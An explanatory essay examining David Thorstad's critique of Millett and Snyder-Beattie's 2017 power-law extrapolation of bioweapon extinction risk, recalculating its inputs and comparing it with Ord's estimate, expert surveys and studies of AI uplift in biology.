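# Thorstad's critique of the power-law estimate of extinction risk from bioweapons

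## The 2017 estimate and its power-law calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, published in the journal *Health Security* in August 2017, gives three separate estimates of the chance that biological weapons will end humanity. One of them takes a power law, a statistical pattern in the death tolls of terrorism and war, and extends it to attacks that kill more than five billion people. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this estimate in *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog series about estimates of existential risk that Thorstad thinks are too high. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation.

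Piers Millett came to the subject from arms control. He had been deputy head of the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, according to a biography from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Andrew Snyder-Beattie later ran the biosecurity programme of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars by the time of an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In 2017 both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Millett was a senior research fellow and Snyder-Beattie was director of research, according to *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), the programme of a session they held for treaty delegates in Geneva that December.

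Millett and Snyder-Beattie ask whether it is worth spending money to reduce a danger that is probably very small. They grant that there are good reasons to doubt that disease could cause human extinction. The disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure, and natural selection often trades a pathogen's deadliness against its ability to spread. But they also cite precedents for catastrophic disease. Disease probably wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their people after contact with Europeans. No known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, contagion, reach and resistance to treatment, but several of these have occurred separately in different diseases, and biotechnology might one day combine them. Since extinction would also prevent all future generations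 from existing, they argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk could be more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity. Showing this requires an estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Three estimates of something that has never happened

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their data on small biological attacks largely from a 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which listed 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each a year. Many of these were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 terrorist incidents killed anyone. In that incident, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, five people died. Attacks by states have killed more people, and one Japanese attack in China during the Second World War started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000. Even that is far from extinction,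 so Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three indirect methods to estimate the risk.

Model 1 is an opinion survey conducted at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The organisers asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answer was 2% for an engineered pandemic that causes human extinction and 0.05% for a natural one. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 2% comes to roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. An advantage of the survey is that it measured opinions about extinction directly. But the answers were subjective, and nobody had corrected for who chose to respond or checked beforehand how well the respondents judged probabilities.

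Model 2 starts from an estimate by Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens sets off a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting yearly risk of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 × 10^-8 and 8 × 10^-7.

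Model 3 is called "Naive Power Law Extrapolation". Extrapolation means using a fitted curve beyond the range of its data. The largest chemical or biological attack in the terrorism data injured or killed about 5,000 people, and Model 3 extends the same curve to attacks a million times larger.

### What a power law is

The English physicist and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson was the first to notice the pattern in human violence. He sorted the conflicts of 1820 to 1945 by death toll and found 188 with about a thousand deaths, 63 with about ten thousand, 24 with about a hundred thousand, five with about a million, and two, the world wars, with about ten million. With each tenfold increase in deaths, the number of conflicts falls to roughly a third.

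A power law turns this regularity into a formula. If X is the number of deaths in an attack, and the smallest attack that counts kills one person, then

P(X > x) = x^(-a)

The left side is the chance that an attack kills more than x people. The exponent a determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. With an exponent of 0.5, one attack in 10 kills more than 100 people, one in 100 kills more than 10,000, and one in 1,000 kills more than a million.

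The formula is tempting to extrapolate because it is scale invariant. Multiplying the size by ten always divides the probability by 10^a, whatever the starting size. With an exponent of 0.5, that factor is about 3.2, so the probability falls by a factor of about 32 from 10 deaths to 10,000, and by the same factor from 10,000 to 10 million. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

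Most familiar quantities don't follow a power law. Human heights, for example, cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) calculated what would happen if the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the same average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. The largest and rarest events in a distribution form its tail. A power law has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare, but not nearly as rare as intuition suggests.

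Studies report power-law exponents in two ways, which causes trouble when people compare them. The formula above describes the cumulative curve, the chance of an event larger than x. Many papers instead describe the density, the relative frequency of events of size x. The density is the rate at which the cumulative curve falls. Differentiating x^(-a) gives a density of a · x^(-(a+1)), so the density exponent is larger by one. For terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, Clauset and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.5, which corresponds to 0.5 in the cumulative formula. Using 1.5 in the cumulative formula by mistake would understate the probability of an attack with more than five billion deaths by a factor of five billion.

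### Model 3 line by line

Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran a short calculation with each of two exponents, one for terrorism and one for war, which they took from earlier studies rather than fitting a curve themselves.

For terrorism they used the 0.5 that Clauset and colleagues had found for chemical and biological attacks, from only 19 events. The chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^-0.5, or 1 divided by about 70,700, which is 0.000014. They assumed one attack a year, in line with the historical count. They also assumed that a tenth of the attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects. Multiplying gives

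0.000014 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.4 × 10^-6 a year,

or one extinction in about 700,000 years.

The war exponent, 0.41, comes from the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*; an earlier draft, Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, sets out the same regularity for the wars between states from 1820 to 1997. These are wars in general. Biological weapons play no part in the fit, so Model 3 has to bring them in afterwards. The share of wars with more than five billion deaths is (5 billion)^-0.41, or about 0.0001. The data contain 97 wars, roughly one every two years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then assumed that bioweapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of these enormous wars, and that a tenth of those cases would end in extinction:

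0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10^-7 a year,

or one extinction in about two million years.

| Input | Terrorism | War | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.5 | 0.41 | Borrowed from Clauset and colleagues (terrorism) and Cederman (war) |
| Chance of more than 5 billion deaths per event | 0.000014 | 0.0001 | Calculated from the exponent |
| Events per year | 1 | 0.5 | Historical counts, assumed to hold in future |
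| Share due to bioweapons | No separate factor | 10% | Assumed |
| Share leading to extinction | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 | Product of the rows above, without the exponent |

The paper gives little evidence for the assumed rows. To support the bioweapons share in war, it notes that states used such weapons in both world wars and developed them during the Cold War. This is little help in estimating the share of war deaths they would cause, which was very small in the world wars. The paper has no data for the 10% chance that five billion deaths would lead to extinction, so that figure is a guess. Such an attack would have left about two billion survivors in 2017, so extinction would have had to come indirectly. Snyder-Beattie still regards this kind of indirect route as the more worrying one. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*,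 a later series of posts, Snyder-Beattie judges that a biological threat is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but finds it harder to rule out a virus that leaves too few survivors to rebuild industrial civilisation.

A power law has no upper limit, so it can assign probability to attacks with more victims than there are people. Taken literally, a curve with an exponent of 0.5 implies that about 85% of attacks with more than five billion victims would have more than seven billion, which was everyone alive at the time. Millett and Snyder-Beattie in effect follow the curve up to five billion and then replace it with their own guess, which hides this problem.

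Two of the other inputs do not quite fit their formulas, and the errors push the estimates in opposite directions. The terrorism curve describes only attacks that injured or killed at least one person, but the rate of one attack a year comes from lists that include many hoaxes and failed attacks. Clauset and colleagues count 19 attacks with casualties over 38 years, or about one every two years, and using that rate halves the terrorism estimate. Their count also includes attacks that only injured people, so a curve for deaths alone would need an even lower rate.

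The slip in the war calculation is larger. Cederman writes the power law with a constant in front, P(S > s) = C · s^D, where S is the size of a war and D, the slope, is -0.41. Model 3 leaves out the constant, which amounts to setting it to 1 and treating the smallest war as one that kills a single person. But the database behind the exponent, the Correlates of War project, admits an interstate war only from about 1,000 battle deaths. That figure is the lower cutoff, the smallest event size from which the power law is taken to hold, and with a lower cutoff m the formula becomes

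P(X > x) = (x/m)^(-a)

Setting m to 1,000 raises the share of wars that kill more than five billion people from 0.0001 to about 0.0018, and the yearly risk from 5 × 10^-7 to about 9 × 10^-6. The published war figure is therefore inconsistent with Model 3's own assumptions, which imply a risk about 17 times higher and make war a greater danger than terrorism. Correcting the figure does not make the extrapolation itself more believable.

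Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the two results as a range, from 5 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4 per century. Since terrorism and war are different ways for the same catastrophe to happen, one could also add the results, which gives about 1.9 × 10^-4, or roughly one chance in 5,000 per century. Either way, Model 3's estimate is near the upper end of Model 2's and more than a hundred times below the survey's 2%. Its similarity to Model 2's estimate is weak corroboration, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie simply chose at least one factor in each calculation.

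Millett and Snyder-Beattie found the totals less interesting than another consequence of the small exponents, which is that rare giant events account for most of the expected deaths when the exponent is below 1. In the formula for terrorism, an exponent of 0.5 and a cap of five billion deaths yield an average of about 140,000 deaths per attack. Attacks with fewer than a million victims contribute about 1,000 of those deaths, and the rest come from attacks far larger than any terrorist has carried out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie see the same tendency in historical records, where the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the great majority of American deaths from terrorism and great-power wars caused most of the deaths from warfare. They conclude that a government trying to minimise expected deaths may do best to concentrate on the worst possible attacks. This advice depends on the far end of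 the curve even more than the extinction estimate does, because the curve must be accurate for attacks that kill millions as well as for those that kill billions.

### How much the authors claimed for it

Millett and Snyder-Beattie express little confidence in their 2017 estimates. They put "naive" in the name of Model 3 and describe all three estimates as "initial guesses or rough order-of-magnitude approximations". They write that the models are useful for comparing risks of very different sizes, but that even these wide estimates could be many orders of magnitude away from the true risk this century. They recommend further research before anyone commits large sums on such unreliable evidence.

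Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the models conservative because historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future danger, technology that could put advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people. They say the astronomer Martin Rees gives humanity about a 50% chance of going extinct, largely because of such technologies, but they leave views like his out of their numbers because including them would require far more contentious arguments. They also allow that better vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance might cut the risk by many orders of magnitude.

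The estimate can fairly be called "conservative" for omitting that technology, but extending the curve to five billion deaths could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. If large attacks get harder to carry out faster than the power law allows, the true risk under the conditions of past attacks and wars might be far below 10^-6. The estimate would then be conservative only if the omitted technology raised the risk above 10^-6.

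"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" also argues that uncertainty about the risk should not reassure anyone. Suppose a model puts the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. An extremely low estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The arithmetic is sound, but the same argument applies to any very low estimate, however someone arrived at it, and the result depends on the probability given to the higher risk. Neither terrorism data nor war data can supply that probability, which was simply set at 1% in the example.

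## What Thorstad objects to, and the replies

David Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog *Reflective Altruism* (Bio(un)ethical, *David Thorstad*). He argues mainly with effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. His series *Exaggerating the risks* covers climate change in Parts 2 to 5 and AI in Parts 6 to 8, and begins discussing biology in Part 9. Part 13 (Thorstad 2023) reviews the biology discussion before turning to the philosopher Toby Ord.

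Leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%, which Thorstad calls "a bit too high". Thorstad also complains that it was hard to get effective altruists to explain what the threat is supposed to be, and so began with the case against a high risk. Parts 9 to 11 give about a dozen reasons to doubt that the risk is high, and Parts 12 and 13 examine the arguments that it is.

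Thorstad stresses that the Christmas Island rat, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite as a precedent, is the only mammal that disease is known to have wiped out, and that it lived on a small, remote island. Human defences are another reason for doubt, since public-health measures other than drugs and vaccines may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Thorstad also quotes a bioweapons expert who judged that the Soviet programme, after 20 years, had produced nothing that would change the outcome of even a battle. A commenter writing as Larks objected that outsiders presumably know least about the most dangerous parts of a secret programme.

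In Part 12, Thorstad concludes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer "little in the way of credible support" for their estimates, even though many of these are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists. He adds that because most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates as high as Ord's, anyone who makes one needs especially detailed and strong arguments. If all this is right, the 2017 paper cannot support an estimate of 1% or more, and people who believe one need support from elsewhere.

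Models 2 and 3 are far below 1%, but the 2% from the 2008 survey is inside the range that Thorstad disputes. The survey gives that range little support, since it recorded conference participants' opinions without their reasons. The complaint about weak support is convincing for Model 2. Thorstad points out that the thousand-page Gryphon Scientific report behind it never mentions existential risk and models no outcome worse than 80 million deaths. The step from there to extinction is therefore Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own assumption, and the last step in Model 3 is also a guess.

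### An estimate Thorstad both rejects and uses

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Ord concedes that bioweapons have killed few people so far, but the record may be too short to generalise from. The recorded deaths also seem to follow a power law, which Ord thinks may favour a high estimate.

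Thorstad answers this in one sentence, saying that power-law estimates "face substantial difficulties" and that "the most friendly published power law estimate" is orders of magnitude below Ord's. "Friendly" here means favourable to people who think the risk is high, and the estimate is presumably Model 3, the subject of the previous post. In Part 13, Thorstad does not list the difficulties or object to the exponent or the curve fitting. The argument there rests on the comparison with Ord's estimate.

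Model 3's terrorism estimate, the published figure closest to Ord's, is about 1.4 × 10^-4 per century, or one chance in 7,000. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 240 times higher. Ord includes a permanent collapse of civilisation while Model 3 counts only extinction, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. A larger problem is that Model 3's war calculation lacks a lower cutoff. Adding a cutoff of 1,000 deaths raises the war estimate to about 9 × 10^-4 per century, which makes Ord's figure less than 40 times higher.

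Thorstad can consistently dismiss Model 3's estimate and still use it, because he accepts it only for the sake of argument. If extending the curve is a sound method, it yields a risk of about 1 in 7,000, and if it is unsound, Ord's appeal to power laws adds nothing. Either way, the power-law argument does not support a risk of 1 in 30.

Because Thorstad calls the estimate poorly supported, he cannot also treat it as an upper limit on the risk or as evidence that the true figure is near it. His argument removes one source of support for Ord's position but leaves open whether Ord has others.

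### What the experts think

Thorstad offers no rival estimate in Part 13. The commenter calebp complained that Thorstad called Ord's number extremely high without justifying the claim or suggesting another figure. When someone pointed to the passage about expert scepticism, calebp accepted that the post was more reasonable than it had first seemed. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends heavily on what experts believe.

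Another commenter, ClimateDoc, asked how Thorstad knew what most experts believe. The evidence ClimateDoc found in Part 10 was two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. One of the papers, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson et al., 2014), disputes several "myths", including that terrorists want biological weapons to kill large numbers of people. Jefferson and colleagues expect any attack to be crude, with far fewer victims than popular scenarios suggest. The dispute with Ord is about the rarest attacks, whereas this claim is about the most likely one. It is compatible with a power law, under which the most likely attack is also small.

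Thorstad replied that the claim about experts was uncontroversial and invited another commenter, Peeter Laas, to confirm it. Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and had spent 13 years on an EU member state's biological advisory board, had already written that the risk could not get anywhere near 1% by 2100 unless laboratories and dangerous agents spread unnecessarily. More recently, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They shared some of this doubt, and Olvera came away thinking that bioweapons are hard to make. But a few interviews cannot establish what most experts think.

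The closest thing to a count comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute report that 80 experts on various risks took part, along with 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk, and seven of those completed the final survey. Their median estimate for human extinction from pathogens by 2100 was 1.01%, compared with 0.012% for the superforecasters.

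| Estimate | Probability | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, over about a century |
| 2008 Oxford survey | 2% | Extinction from an engineered pandemic before 2100 |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, any pathogen |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, any pathogen |
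| Model 3, terrorism | 0.014% | Extinction, per century |
| Model 3, war as published | 0.005% | Extinction, per century |
| Model 3, war with a cutoff of 1,000 deaths | 0.09% | Extinction, per century |

A commenter writing as JWS, who admires much of Thorstad's work, accused Thorstad of citing the tournament's results selectively. Part 11 reports that the superforecasters lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament, but leaves out that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. JWS also doubted that a gap between 1% and 3.3% amounts to deep scepticism.

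That criticism is fair, but the seven specialists are poor evidence for the opposite view. The organisers recruited partly through the Effective Altruism Forum and organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the specialists are unlikely to be representative of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions. The two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular dangers, such as laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of almost a hundred. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates with their answers on particular dangers, or that the experts had in mind dangers the questions did not cover.

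So neither the tournament nor the papers in Part 10 show that most experts reject Ord's estimate. Thorstad can still ask for a strong argument on the grounds that the event is specific and unprecedented, but he can't appeal to an expert consensus, because nobody has measured one.

### Technology that the record leaves out

The main reply to Thorstad is that past attacks don't limit what future technology will make possible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the same point about their own models. Ord argues that as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use, more people can misuse it, and it becomes more likely that one of them wants to. He told 80,000 Hours that the pool containing such people could become "thousands or millions of times larger".

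Model 3 assumes one attack a year. If everything else stayed the same, Ord would need about 240 attacks a year to raise the terrorism estimate to 1 in 30 per century. A thousandfold increase in the number of people with access to a technique would be more than enough if attacks increased in proportion. But people with access may not be able to use the technique well, and Ord doesn't estimate how many of the new people would try or succeed. Thorstad complains that at this point in the book Ord asks what would happen if a group like Aum Shinrikyo could create a global pandemic, and offers this question in place of an argument.

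Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, is also the main example of a group with the motive. Ord writes that it sought to destroy humanity, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say much the same, but Thorstad argues in another series that this is false. Even JWS thought Thorstad did well to test that example. Without it, there is less evidence that such groups exist, though people with the same aim could still appear.

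Steven Byrnes pressed the point about technology in a comment on Part 13. Thorstad had cited experts who found little empirical support for fears about amateur biology. Byrnes replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. The Soviet programme is limited as evidence for the same reason, since it had only the science of its day. Byrnes also objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. He argued that the right reference class (the set of past events taken as a guide) would be 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19.

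Vasco Grilo, who had reposted Thorstad's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with part of this but thought evidence could still help. For example, one could check whether laboratory accidents became more common as DNA sequencing became cheaper, and project the trend forward. Grilo added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect of new technology is uncertain. Grilo expected the risk to rise but thought Ord's number looked high.

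Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, makes a more serious objection to the power law. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), Kaufman concedes that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people. But terrorists use violence for political ends, and Kaufman is more worried about people who think the world would be better off without humans. They would have no interest in a small attack, which would cause suffering without bringing them closer to their goal. If Kaufman is right, such people are missing from the record because they have never had the means to act, and we can learn almost nothing about them from the frequency of small attacks. Extending the curve from small attacks to enormous ones assumes that the same process produces both.

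In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie likewise says that past bioterrorism was rare and weak mostly because technology was limited. Thorstad's objection to Ord applies here too. These arguments are good reasons not to treat Model 3 as an upper limit, but none of them produces a figure of 1 in 30.

### Counting people instead of attacks

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, bring technology into an estimate by starting from the people who might carry out an attack. They model a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. Actors range in power from lone amateurs to governments, and their power follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

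The number of steps then determines who is most dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 90% chance of completing each step and an amateur 10%, and that there are a million amateurs for every government, all of them trying. With ten steps, the government succeeds about 35% of the time, while the million amateurs together can expect 0.0001 successes. With two steps, the government's chance rises to 81%, but the amateurs can expect 10,000 successes. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit when the chain is long, but weaker actors quickly become more likely as it gets shorter. One very hard step can still prevent the amateurs from succeeding even if all the others become easy.

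This would explain how wider access could increase the danger, as Ord argues. New technology could remove steps or make them easier, and the danger could then grow much faster than the number of past attacks would suggest. But Sandberg and Nelson's result concerns who would be responsible if an event occurred. Estimating the probability of an event also requires knowing how many people would try.

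Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives numbers of this kind for individuals and very small groups. Righetti estimates how many people could make a suitable virus without being stopped, what fraction would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. Together these give a 0.15% yearly chance of such an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, rising to 1.0% if AI teaches laboratory skills and helps to plan attacks. Several inputs are still judgements, but critics can dispute them one at a time. Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

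Recent studies disagree about how much AI would change the rate of attacks. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts thought safeguards could bring the risk back close to 0.3%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with just the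 internet. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case, since AI models have improved since mid-2025. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters before and after they learned the laboratory results. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

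Even a fivefold increase in attacks of every size would raise Model 3's terrorism estimate only to about 7 × 10^-4 per century, nearly 50 times lower than Ord's. The experts' starting figure of 0.3% is close to what Model 3 implies. With an exponent of 0.5 and one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack with more than 100,000 deaths is (100,000)^-0.5, or about 0.3%. The match may be a coincidence, because Parry and colleagues count accidents as well as attacks, and the terrorism data count injuries as well as deaths. The match also doesn't test the rest of the extrapolation, which extends to five billion deaths, 50,000 times as many.

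## Whether the power law can be extended to billions of deaths

Thorstad doesn't list the difficulties with power-law estimates, but testing Model 3's assumptions one at a time reveals several. Published critics have mostly written about the shape of the curve for very large events, but simple arithmetic on the figures in the 2017 paper and the studies it draws on also shows problems with the exponent and the attack rate.

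The deadliest bioterror attack in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's record, the anthrax letters, killed five people. Five billion deaths would be nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Including chemical attacks and counting injuries reduces the gap to six orders of magnitude, because the data list 5,012 casualties for the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The gap is far smaller for wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a figure of about 73 million deaths for the Second World War. Five billion is about 70 times that, or just under two orders of magnitude more.

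### Where the 0.5 comes from

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the same source for both of their exponents, apparently Cederman's 2003 paper, which is about wars. The terrorism exponent more likely comes from Clauset and colleagues, who fitted a separate curve to each type of weapon.

The 19 attacks used to estimate the 0.5 caused about 5,200 casualties (dead and injured), an average of 274 each. The Tokyo attack, which killed 13 people, accounts for 5,012 of these casualties, and the other 18 attacks averaged about 11 each. Clauset and colleagues themselves call the Tokyo figure erroneously high.

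A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much depends on Tokyo. For a power law that starts at one casualty, the best-fitting exponent is approximately

a = n / (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ)

where n is the number of attacks and the x's are their sizes. With 19 attacks and an exponent of 0.5, the logarithms must add up to 38, and Tokyo contributes 8.5 of that. Without Tokyo the exponent is 18 / 29.5, or about 0.6. This small change makes an attack with more than five billion deaths about nine times less likely.

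Ordinary sampling error matters even more. Clauset and colleagues report a standard error of 0.2, so exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 are both quite compatible with their data. With an exponent of 0.3, one attack in 800 would kill more than five billion people, compared with one in six million with an exponent of 0.7.

Other kinds of terrorism have steeper curves, on which large attacks are rarer. Clauset and colleagues' results correspond to an exponent of 0.9 for arson, 1.37 for firearms and 1.52 for explosives. The exponent for deaths in terrorism as a whole is 1.38. If biological attacks had an exponent of 1.4, the chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people would fall from 1.4 × 10^-5 to about 3 × 10^-14, a factor of roughly 500 million.

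But the steeper exponent isn't necessarily right. If chemical and biological attacks follow a flatter curve, they could be rare among ordinary attacks and still make up most of the largest ones. A curve fitted to all terrorism would then miss the danger. In Clauset and colleagues' fits, the curve for chemical and biological attacks overtakes the curve for all terrorism at about 9,000 casualties. Chemical and biological attacks are a subset of all terrorism, so at least one of the curves must be wrong beyond that point. The largest attack in their data had 5,213 casualties, so the data can't show which.

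### Attacks that killed nobody

Under Model 3's formula, every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 recorded bioterror incidents killed anyone. With an exponent of 0.5, about 32% of attacks, or 13 of the 42, should kill ten or more people, but none did. If the formula described these incidents, the chance that none would kill ten or more people would be about one in nine million.

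A defender could reasonably answer that the curve never described hoaxes and failed attempts, but then the attack rate has to exclude them too. Counting only the one fatal attack cuts the estimate about fortyfold, from 1.4 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-8 a year. Counting the 19 attacks with casualties only halves it, but nearly all of those casualties were injuries in Tokyo.

A single event is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal attack every eight years to one every 1,700 years.

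### Why curves bend in the tail

Many quantities follow the straight line of a power law at first but then fall below it. Sometimes this is because of a physical limit, such as the amount of land available for a wildfire to burn. A truncated power law models the drop with a factor that rapidly reduces the probability beyond a certain size. A lognormal distribution, which can arise when many independent factors multiply together, curves gently along its whole length, so a short stretch of it can easily look like a straight line.

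Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, faced this problem with far better data than Model 3 has. They studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. A power law with an exponent of 1.4 fitted the attacks with at least ten deaths, but so did a lognormal and a stretched exponential, and they couldn't distinguish between the three with a statistical test. They then removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size. The power law gave 30% to 35%, the stretched exponential 19% and the lognormal 11%.

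The three curves differ by a factor of about three at 2,749 deaths, a size that terrorists have reached. This is tolerable for Clauset and Woodard's purposes, because on every curve such an attack was no freak event. But the curves diverge further for larger attacks. Suppose that Model 3's exponent is 0.5 for the smallest attacks and rises by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size. At 5,000 casualties, its curve would be about half as high as one with a constant exponent of 0.5, and 19 attacks would be too few to reveal the difference. At five billion, it would be more than 200 times lower.

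In 2026 the blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the curve for terrorism in general to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years, which titotal presents as an example of a number not to take very seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it by another seven. A very slight downward curve would make the answer at least 1,000 times lower. titotal adds that the exponent has changed considerably over time. Part of that change may come from the data, because Clauset and colleagues found that the exponent rose from about 1 to 1.5 after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. At five billion deaths, a shift of that size changes the probability by a factor of about 70,000.

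The table changes one part of Model 3's terrorism calculation at a time and keeps the assumption that a tenth of attacks that kill more than five billion people lead to extinction.

| Change | Yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | 1.4 × 10^-6 |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 1.6 × 10^-8 |
| Exponent of 1.4 | 3 × 10^-15 |
| Only fatal bioterror attacks counted | 3 × 10^-8 |
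| Exponent rising by 0.05 per tenfold increase | 6 × 10^-9 |

Other evidence favours power laws. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted them to the individual attacks and battles within 273 armed conflicts, and separately to the attacks of 60 terrorist groups. Most of the exponents were close to 1.5. The researchers then used a third of the conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the rest, and power laws did better than lognormals. The predictions worked best for events with tens of deaths and were weaker for the largest ones, where data are sparse. This is a good reason to use a power law within the range of the data, but very weak evidence that one holds for attacks a million times larger.

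### What the population limit does

World population is the one limit that nobody disputes. When the exponent is below 1, an unlimited power law has an infinite average, which is impossible for a death toll. Cirillo and Taleb found a way around this in their study of 565 conflicts since AD 1. They convert each death toll y into a stretched value

z = L − H · ln((H − y) / (H − L))

where H is the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015, and L is the smallest toll that counts. The stretching moves the limit to infinity, so they can fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched values and then convert back.

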